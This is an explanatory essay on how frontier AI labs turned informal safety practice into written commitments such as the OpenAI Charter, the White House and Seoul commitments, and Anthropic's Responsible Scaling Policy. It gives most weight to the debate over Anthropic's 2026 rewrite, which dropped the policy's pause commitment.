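# How informal safety habits at AI labs became formal written commitments

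## Lab safety practice before and after written policies

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Before a lab releases a model, its staff test it for dangerous abilities, decide who may use it and for what, and sometimes hold it back. Around 2019, labs made most of these decisions through habit and conversation. Over the next seven years they put much of that practice into writing, and by the end of 2025 two American states had passed laws requiring some of these written policies. The labs' published policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, and they describe how a company tests for catastrophic risks from its most capable models and how it responds to them.

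### Tacit judgment, codification and ossification

Codification turns a practice based on habit and judgment into written rules with named steps, triggers and responsibilities. For example, a lab might always have asked a few biologists to try out a new model before release. It codifies that habit when it writes down which models need the test, what the biologists must attempt, which results count as alarming and who then decides what to do. Codification is easiest when tasks are frequent and similar, because people can see what separated the good outcomes from the bad. Frontier model releases are harder to codify because they are rarer and vary more.

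Much of what a lab would want to codify is tacit judgment, which skilled practitioners can exercise but cannot fully state as rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". The philosophical paper *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* opens with his example that people recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot tell how.

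In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. American groups had already built one and written instructions existed, but everyone who got the laser working had also learned something essential through personal contact and discussion. Collins later decided that he had treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that some knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". People are keeping it secret, or it does not occur to them that a newcomer needs to be told. Anyone who takes the trouble can write this knowledge down, a bit at a time. He contrasts it with collective tacit knowledge, which rests on a group's shared sense of what is acceptable and which, as far as he can foresee, nobody can put into rules. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but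 not the judgment of how much variation in the finished product is tolerable.

An AI lab depends on both kinds of tacit knowledge. Some of it, such as which virologist the team calls or which questions tripped up the previous model, is unwritten only because nobody has written it down yet. Deciding that a model's laboratory advice would seriously help an amateur, or that an odd result deserves a week's delay, seems to rely more on a sense that colleagues share. A policy can name who must decide and by when, and still leave the decision itself to that shared sense. Collins adds that the kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the people who have them. A lab writing its rules may therefore find it hard to tell which of its habits can be captured in writing.

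Some of the laser builders had copied a short electrical lead from existing designs without realising that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that it is odd to say they knew something none of them had noticed. A habit can still work for reasons nobody has noticed, and a rule-writer who records only what the staff believe to be important will leave it out.

A written rule ossifies when people keep following or defending it after it has stopped serving its purpose. This tends to happen when an organisation rewards conformity, so that conforming becomes an aim in itself. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a situation in which this can happen. OpenAI at first limited the length of the texts that customers could generate with GPT-3, its 2020 language model, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing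 long articles. A pilot study then found that such limits had little effect on policy violations, and within two years the staff had publicly changed their minds, saying that short posts might be the greater danger. If they had kept enforcing the limit because the policy required it, the rule would have ossified.

### How labs decided between 2018 and 2020

OpenAI was then a research lab small enough that the people who trained a model, worried about its misuse and decided on its release could talk to one another directly. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a decision about a single model made without a written policy on when to withhold one. Its handling of GPT-3 a year later was more organised but still case by case. OpenAI started with a private test group, reviewed customers' proposed uses, set quotas, and tried riskier applications with a few customers before allowing them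 more widely.

The eight employees who wrote that account were describing their own work and had every reason to present it well, so their admissions are its most informative part. They had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, and so had filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than they might have. Using their expert judgment, they had prepared for political disinformation, which was a real danger, but had missed spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, both of which turned out to be common.

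The labs' written statements on safety were general. The most prominent was the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, a single page on how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most of the page lists aims, such as avoiding uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. But OpenAI also feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The specifics would follow in "case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

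The clause sets out a condition and a response, but applying it would take judgment at every point. OpenAI did not say who would estimate a rival's chances, how anyone would establish that the rival was value-aligned, what the assistance would consist of, or when the company would consider these questions. This may have seemed sufficient to colleagues who trusted each other's reading of the field, but an outsider could not tell whether the company was keeping the promise.

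OpenAI nonetheless continued to cite the clause as a sign of good faith. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 the chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, a list of five principles that does not include the clause. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before it proceeds. Altman promised transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the clause. The Charter was still on the company's website in June.

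### Why the labs began to write

AI labs put their safety habits in writing partly because they grew. A research group can run on shared understanding because its members have worked side by side, as the successful laser builders had with their contacts. A company cannot rely on this once it opens its models to the public and keeps hiring people who were not there when the habits formed. By early 2022, OpenAI had caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, and its staff conceded that they had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse where they had no clear policy. This is direct but limited evidence that missing rules had slowed safety work.

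The first joint text came out three months later. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), issued jointly with its competitors Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended that providers publish rules of use, enforce them with measures such as rate limits and approval of applications, document known weaknesses and disclose what they learn. OpenAI was already doing several of these things with GPT-3. The three companies expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time" and attached no deadlines or penalties. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed supportive statements.

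Governments wanted written policies because they could not inspect informal habits or compare them across companies. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* reports that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published outlines of their safety policies for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The government published its own catalogue of emerging safety processes alongside these outlines for reference, but did not require companies to follow it.

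Competition also pushed labs toward written commitments. A lab that spends a month on testing loses that month to rivals that don't, and other labs can adopt a practice once it is written down. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs said openly that they hoped other providers would adopt their practices. But the same fear of falling behind gives every company a motive to keep its own wording loose.

Writing policies early also gave companies a say in what regulators would later require. The text of the voluntary commitments they made at the White House in 2023 describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Two years later, California required large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already been publishing similar documents for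 some time, so legislators had a model to draw on. The resemblance does not prove that any of the companies wrote its policy to influence legislators.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted them in July 2023, and eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised to red-team their models (have people try to make them fail or cause harm), share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and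 build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments gave the most detail on red-teaming. Testers were to pay significant attention to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to cyberattacks, to a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, to its capacity to copy itself, and to bias and discrimination. The commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so no model then on the market had to undergo the new testing. The commitments also did not require a company to respond to a bad test result in any particular way. A developer that found its model could help people make weapons could meet the commitment by having run the test and reporting as much as it could responsibly disclose. The companies intended the commitments to hold until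 regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, agreed to a text that attached consequences to test results. The British and South Korean governments announced it at a summit in Seoul, and the policy archive AGORA reproduces it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, monitor how close its models come to them, and decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. It would continue developing or deploying the model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies undertook "not to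 develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could achieve this. They also promised to publish a framework explaining these measures before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The preamble repeats the eight White House items almost word for word as "current best practices".

The companies still make the decisive judgments themselves, choosing the thresholds with input from governments "as appropriate" and assessing whether the remaining risk is low enough. They may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why. They may also withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. But they accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which went further than OpenAI's Charter.

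The deadline seems to have had an effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, also counts twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Its list includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories; the missing six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel arrangement in China, in which seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess models before release and to keep testing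 them afterwards.

### Four strengths of written rule

Companies that sign these texts take on very different obligations. The weakest form is a principle, which states a value or a direction but leaves open what follows from it in a particular case. Most of the OpenAI Charter consists of principles, as does the 2022 guidance. A public goal is specific work that a company says it will deliver. Outsiders can see whether the company delivered it, but if it didn't, the only penalty is damage to its reputation. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a certain date is an example.

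A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, requires safeguards Y to be in place if a model has capability X. The most demanding version is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready.

An authority outside the company can act on a breach of a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Such a law can hold a company to its framework while leaving it considerable freedom over what the framework requires. Companies sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models voluntarily, but they may use it to show that they meet binding obligations. Legal duties are still the exception, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described most risk management initiatives as voluntary.

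| Date | Step | Main strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter | Principle |
| 2019 | OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2 model and releases it in stages | None; a decision about one model |
| June 2022 | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs publish joint deployment guidance | Principle |
| July 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House commitments | Public goal |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first frontier safety framework | Conditional commitment |
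| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Conditional commitment |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | Conditional commitment |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies accept the Seoul commitments | Public goal and conditional commitment |
| September and December 2025 | California and New York enact the first state laws on frontier frameworks | Legal duty |
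| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with frameworks | Mostly conditional commitment |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the RSP and drops its pause commitment | Public goal in place of part of a conditional commitment |

The last column is a simplification, because a single document can mix rules of several strengths. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, in nine of them. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for updating the policy itself. The wording also differs: Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot make the model safer, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

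## Three views of what written commitments did

A company that publishes a frontier safety framework is telling the public that the document will affect what the company does. People who helped write such policies, and people who criticised them from the start, disagree about whether the documents have had that effect. Some argue that a written commitment makes a company do safety work it would otherwise postpone. Others think that rules fixed before the science is ready lead to bad decisions. The harshest critics say a company cannot bind itself with a promise it is free to rewrite.

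Most of the argument is about Anthropic's RSP, which the company rewrote in February 2026, removing its pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, although he had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Even one of his most persistent critics agrees that the old text was unworkable.

### Commitments as a forcing function

METR, then called ARC Evals, made the original case for these policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or building stronger ones. A good policy would specify the warning signs, tests to catch them early, and the protections needed to contain the danger. It would also say whether the developer was prepared to pause if a model passed the limit before the protections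 were ready. Outsiders would need some way to check that the developer was following the policy and was not changing it hastily or in secret.

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent anyone, including its own staff, from getting this help from the model, and prevent anyone from stealing the weights and removing the restrictions. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not prevent the theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

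This arrangement gives the people who want the next model a reason to want safety work too. Better security would otherwise be one more project competing for engineers, but under a policy the next model has to wait until the security team has finished. METR presented the policy as committing a developer to succeed at its protective measures "if it wants to keep scaling up AI capabilities" past a dangerous point. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea's design, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around the most important protections and making a pause more likely if they were late.

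The argument also depends on timing. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, observed that companies and governments are more willing to give up value they might have in the future than value they already have. The strictest conditions in an RSP apply only to models that do not exist yet, so a company can accept them without giving up anything it already has. METR hoped that the conditional form would also win over people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who thinks it is too early to worry can both accept a rule that stops development only if dangerous capabilities appear. This works only if tests for those capabilities are accurate, and METR warned that the science of such tests was very new and might not yield measures that caught real dangers without constant false alarms.

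Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published eight months after the company adopted the policy, gives a more specific reason why it had tried to define in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk. If a company decides what counts as alarming only after the results are in, with a launch date approaching, everyone involved has a motive to find them acceptable. Anthropic thought clear commitments would help it resist that pressure, but might also produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds".

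Anthropic was already uneasy about how much to fix in writing, because it expected overly specific requirements to become outdated where the research was unsettled. For its security standard, it therefore proposed to fix only the goal of keeping out attackers without state backing, and to leave the particular controls open. Before relying on the controls, it would list them in detail, ask disinterested experts to review them and get the board's approval. This approach specifies who must be convinced but leaves much of the technical judgment to people with the relevant expertise.

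When it announced the third version of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) described what it had hoped the first would achieve. Its own staff would treat important safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. Competitors would adopt similar policies, in what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When a model reached a threshold, the company would use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Anthropic also hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models needed safeguards that no company could build alone, such as strong protection against misuse by states.

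Hubinger argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of the companies have accepted a safety standard and the other 20% are pressing ahead without it, because the solution is obvious. METR expected regulators to be able to copy practices that companies had already tried, and to hire the people who had carried them out.

Neither METR nor Christiano thought that voluntary policies would be enough. METR edited its post a month after publication because readers worried that it would seem to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Defenders of the policies therefore need to show only that companies did more safety work, or did it sooner, than they would have without them, not that the policies made AI safe.

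### Rules written before the science is ready

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to concentrate on the RSP. On the day the company released the new version, he published a long defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026). He was speaking for himself, not the company, but he was also an employee defending a change he had promoted for a year.

He still wants policies to act as forcing functions, and he believes the old RSP led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) than it would have built otherwise. He objects to rigid promises about a future that is hard to foresee. Such a promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted well, but harder to do the right thing if it has predicted badly. Rigid promises therefore make less sense the less confident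 a company is in its predictions, and Anthropic wrote the first RSP about models several generations away.

Karnofsky thinks that safety staff are often the first to suffer from a bad commitment, because they do much of the work of complying with it, which leaves them less time for what should be their priorities. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also follow its wording while neglecting its purpose. He calls this "goodharting", after the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. Colleagues who have sacrificed a lot for small gains in safety may turn against safety policies altogether. He therefore wants as much risk reduction as possible per unit of "business pain". He contrasts this with the attitude of people who give business goals no weight and want companies to promise as much as possible, as strictly as possible.

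A severe rule may also affect the judgment that triggers it. If declaring a threshold crossed would halt the company's work, the people making the assessment are under pressure to conclude that the model is still below it, and Karnofsky says he felt that pressure. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had reasoned that fixing tests in advance would keep commercial pressure out. Both arguments can be right, depending on the test. A clear numerical result is hard to explain away, but when someone has to interpret an ambiguous result, a heavier penalty makes it harder to answer honestly. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

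Karnofsky proposes that a good target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious target takes more than business as usual. To judge whether a target is achievable, the company has to ask the people who would do the work. He thinks the RSP's most advanced requirements would have failed this test, because he saw no plausible way to secure model weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost as drastically. He compares setting targets to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he were trying to beat his own record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

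A target is robustly beneficial if it still looks like a good use of people's time compared with what else they could be doing. Engineers working on high security for model weights, for example, might reduce risk more by fixing many small weaknesses across the company. Similarly, a model that firmly resists jailbreaks on a few subjects may not be safer than one that resists them moderately well on many.

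The requirements in the old RSP came from a different question, what it would take to keep the risk low. Karnofsky accepts part of the blame because he helped METR propose commitments of that kind. He had assumed that companies would push back against anything they could not do, and that the policies would change a good deal as people learned from them. Instead, he found that many people treated the RSP as a "sacred cow" and any loosening of it as dishonourable. In effect, he is describing ossification that outside supporters of the policy helped to cause.

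He also argues that the old table of capability thresholds and required safeguards served at once as advice on what would make AI safe worldwide, a framework for assessing risk in public, and a work plan for one company. These uses call for different kinds of text. Advice to the world should include whatever is necessary, even if no company can do it alone, while a work plan should contain tasks the staff can finish. Assessors need to be free to report bad news, which is difficult if the same document requires the company to stop work in response.

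The new RSP puts its advice in a separate set of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it will promote but does not promise to follow if other developers don't. For example, developers whose models reach certain thresholds should present a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

The public assessment is published as a Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to releasing every three to six months. According to Anthropic, these reports explain how its models' capabilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, estimate the overall risk, and describe any gaps between its own measures and its advice to the industry. A Risk Report does not have to show that the company has met a standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, because a bad conclusion no longer triggers a drastic self-imposed penalty.

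The work plan is now a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal is to develop a red-teaming method, probably heavily automated, that achieves more than the combined work of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. It still makes a few promises that do not depend on what its competitors do, including one to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

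The Roadmap is not backed by the threat of a pause, so the pressure to follow it has to come from elsewhere. Karnofsky believes the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who got in the way met resistance. Embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews could still put that kind of pressure on staff. He concedes that these are weaker incentives than the prospect of having to stop training models, and that he cannot be sure they will work. The new policy also does not guarantee good Risk Reports. He is relying on committed staff to write good ones and on outsiders to compare different companies' reports.

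Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In one, Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Even a crude threshold forces somebody to make a decision at some point, which a series of reports may never do.

Mowshowitz objected that anyone who wants to avoid a binding promise can plead uncertainty about the future. He also pointed out that only public anger enforced the old commitments. Karnofsky regrets that people react so strongly when a company loosens its policy, but if they stopped reacting, the company could break a promise with little consequence. This is a problem for Karnofsky's remedy because the Roadmap also relies on embarrassment, and a company will be embarrassed only if people mind when it lowers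 its goals.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the new policy an improvement and thinks the old approach distorted incentives and judgment. He still felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version. He complained that the debate about Anthropic's promises had left too little attention for whether what it promised was useful, and asked people to criticise the Roadmap and the methods behind the Risk Reports instead.

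### Promises that the author can rewrite

Critics called the policies too loose within weeks of the first RSP. Simeon Campos, who had been working on AI standards and studying safety rules in other dangerous industries, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) under the name simeon_c. He argued that ordinary risk management begins by deciding how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the theoretical chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Anthropic had described certain dangers from its next class of models only as "unlikely", which could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. If the harm happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

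Campos objected most strongly to METR's suggestion that a developer might continue past its own limits if less careful rivals were racing ahead. He called this the "white knight clause" and said it killed commitments, since every company can see itself as the responsible one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing power from becoming concentrated. He did not think a company should decide whether to increase a catastrophic risk to everyone else.

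Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state separately which measures would be sufficient and ought to become law. A participant in another discussion from that autumn, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), also disliked the name and suggested "Scaling Policies". Anthropic kept the name, but in 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which was fairly close to Campos's second request.

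Hubinger replied under Campos's post that he too thought the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the important question was whether adopting them would make stronger regulation easier to pass later. He believed it would, because governments would keep getting new opportunities to legislate as AI's economic impact grew. But Campos expected dangerous models to arrive before anyone could correct a weak first law.

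The argument became more personal after the 2026 rewrite. In the comments under Karnofsky's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He recalled that when someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy.

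Hubinger responded that he had been describing the policy's text and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change it. Habryka found this evasive. He wrote that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they did not. He gave a hypothetical example in which LessWrong assures a worried user that it has committed never to share private messages, then a week later amends its privacy policy, gives the messages to strangers and explains that it had only been describing the old version.

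The analogy describes users' expectations well, but it is less fair about timing, since Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the point of having to pause. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke its promises but gives it credit for saying so in advance. Habryka's position is also more moderate than his tone. He called the old RSP "obviously unworkable", thought Anthropic was right to drop it, and did not want the company to pause merely because of the old text. But he thought people who break a promise should answer for it even when breaking it is the right decision.

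Karnofsky rejects the idea that the company could revise the policy whenever it liked. He began arguing for the change in February 2025, and getting it through took a year of hard work. This is evidence that the policy was hard to change, but the obstacles were all inside the company. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could join early discussion of a new approach from January 2025 and could read near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. Outsiders who had relied on the old promise had no comparable notice and no vote.

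In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote that the purpose of a commitment is that people can count on it when conditions are unfavourable. He accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the RSP as firmer than it was in order to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation.

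Thomas conceded that no version of the RSP had been clear about what a "commitment" was, and that the early ones contained "huge decision-critical ambiguities". He also admitted that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, including himself, had made the promises sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. But he disputed the charge about regulation. He said the idea had been to try the rules voluntarily so that governments could adopt them if they worked, and that one advantage of this approach was that a bad rule would not already be law.

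Other critics had never wanted to rely on company promises. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A commenter defending the letter under Hubinger's post argued that a company pausing on its own would still face competitive pressure, first not to pause and then to resume as soon as it could. The commenter wanted limits to come from outside, with developers required to show an external body that going further is safe. Hubinger thought the campaign for a pause was too vague for governments to act on. He argued that anyone who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask for that condition in an RSP.

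By 2026 Habryka had concluded that the whole approach had diverted the AI safety community from more useful work. He estimated that around 60% of the community's talent and funding had moved into plans built on conditional commitments and the tests to support them, when it could have gone into arguing for direct limits on AI development. "If-then commitments are dead," he wrote under Karnofsky's essay. Another participant in the thread replied that governments had shown even less interest in slowing AI immediately, and that a global pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of valuable time with the models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. METR's staff disputed how much talent their organisation had absorbed. Nobody in the exchange could show what a campaign for direct limits would have achieved. Hubinger partly agreed with Habryka, saying that people should now put less weight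 on the original case for RSPs because it had depended on governments turning them into regulation.

### The escape clause

Some defenders of the rewrite say the old promise had always been conditional. From the beginning, Anthropic's RSP had contained an escape clause, which let the company relax its own rules under stated conditions. Whether this answers the charge that Anthropic broke its promise depends on the version of the clause.

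METR had proposed such a clause to prevent a situation in which cautious developers slow down and reckless ones do not. Under its proposal, a developer could continue only if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

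Anthropic broadened the conditions under which it might loosen its restrictions, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic said that it might do so in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Under the second version of its policy, it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it lowered its own safeguards in that case, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

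| Text | Where the developer starts | What allows it to move |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Pause until protections are ready | Unacceptable risk from others, after every other remedy has failed |
| RSP, first version, 2023 | Pause until safeguards are ready | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a catastrophe |
| RSP, second version | Pause until safeguards are ready | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
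| RSP, third version, 2026 | Existing safeguards and a few unconditional promises | Stronger safeguards if competitors adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's earlier commitments were "conditional in principle". That is a fair reading of the second version but a stretch for the first, whose exception covered a situation close to the end of the world, not ordinary competition. Campos had noticed the difference in 2023, when he said he was glad Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of METR's clause.

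Even the broader wording does not cover everything the new policy allows. Mowshowitz points out that the old exception applied when someone else was passing a threshold, while Anthropic is now willing to pass one first. He also objects to the difference in tone, because a reader of the old text would have thought the clause was meant for emergencies and would not have guessed that Anthropic would hold back only if its rivals did too. Habryka says that none of the employees he spoke to described the promise as depending on other companies. He makes an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he found consistent over the years.

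The clause also mattered less than one might expect from the argument about it. In 2026 Anthropic amended the whole policy instead of invoking the clause. It had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and an amendment requires neither a reckless competitor nor a declaration that the company's work has become unsafe. Karnofsky considered waiting and using the clause when the time came. He decided against it because he expected that the announcement would alarm nobody and that other companies would conclude they could scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

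### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more favourable as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause if its safeguards were not ready, but it would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and rely on the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that it was adding only a little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep.

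They found some of the replacements valuable. Risk Reports cover models used only within Anthropic if these pose significant extra risks, and give the reasons for going ahead with development and deployment. No other frontier company was doing this in a structured way. Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguards, and it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective ones if it could do so at comparable cost.

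But Williams and Freund also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pause commitment would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. They did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic acknowledged a high level of risk in a Risk Report and justified deployment anyway. They were less worried than some because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

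Williams and Freund's suggestions show that Anthropic had more than three options. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its Roadmap, or required its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. The board must approve a Risk Report only in special cases, such as when Anthropic decides to proceed partly because it would add little to the risk its competitors already create. Anthropic needs an outside reviewer only if a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". They also argue that Anthropic, having blamed collective competition for its retreat, should have been pushing harder for regulation.

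They think whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. That is a reasonable position on a policy that was only weeks old, but it does not resolve the larger disagreement.

### Questions that divide the views

Part of that disagreement is about what happens to skilled judgment when a company writes it down. Someone who values written commitments because they force companies to do the work can accept some loss of judgment, since a crude rule that gets the work done may be better than a subtle judgment that nobody acts on. Karnofsky's argument is stronger if the loss is serious and people satisfy the text while missing the danger. Staged release and red-teaming are good cases for examining this loss, because labs practised both before they had rules for them.

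Which view is right also depends largely on whether anyone can measure a capability threshold. If a test can show clearly that a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic's 2024 case for deciding in advance is persuasive. If it cannot, the company's own staff must interpret the results when the company has the most to lose. Karnofsky would then be right about the pressure on them, and Campos would be right that outsiders cannot hold the company to its word.

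A lab may have hired security staff and built new safeguards because of its written policy, but it may also have done so because customers, governments or its own employees wanted them. The most useful evidence that a policy changed a lab's conduct would be work that the lab did because of the policy and that similar labs without one did not do.

Keeping an easy promise is little evidence that a company would keep a hard one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that as far as he can recall, AI companies have broken their safety promises every time keeping them would have required a major sacrifice, with one exception. Karnofsky also does not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Yudkowsky concludes that such promises deserve no credence, while Karnofsky would rather ask companies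 for things they will actually do.

Nearly everyone in the dispute wants some outside enforcement, and even Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave safety to the companies. But his warning about rigid rules also applies to laws, perhaps more strongly. Anthropic needed a year to change a policy it fully controlled, and a legislature may need much longer to fix a bad law.

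## Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

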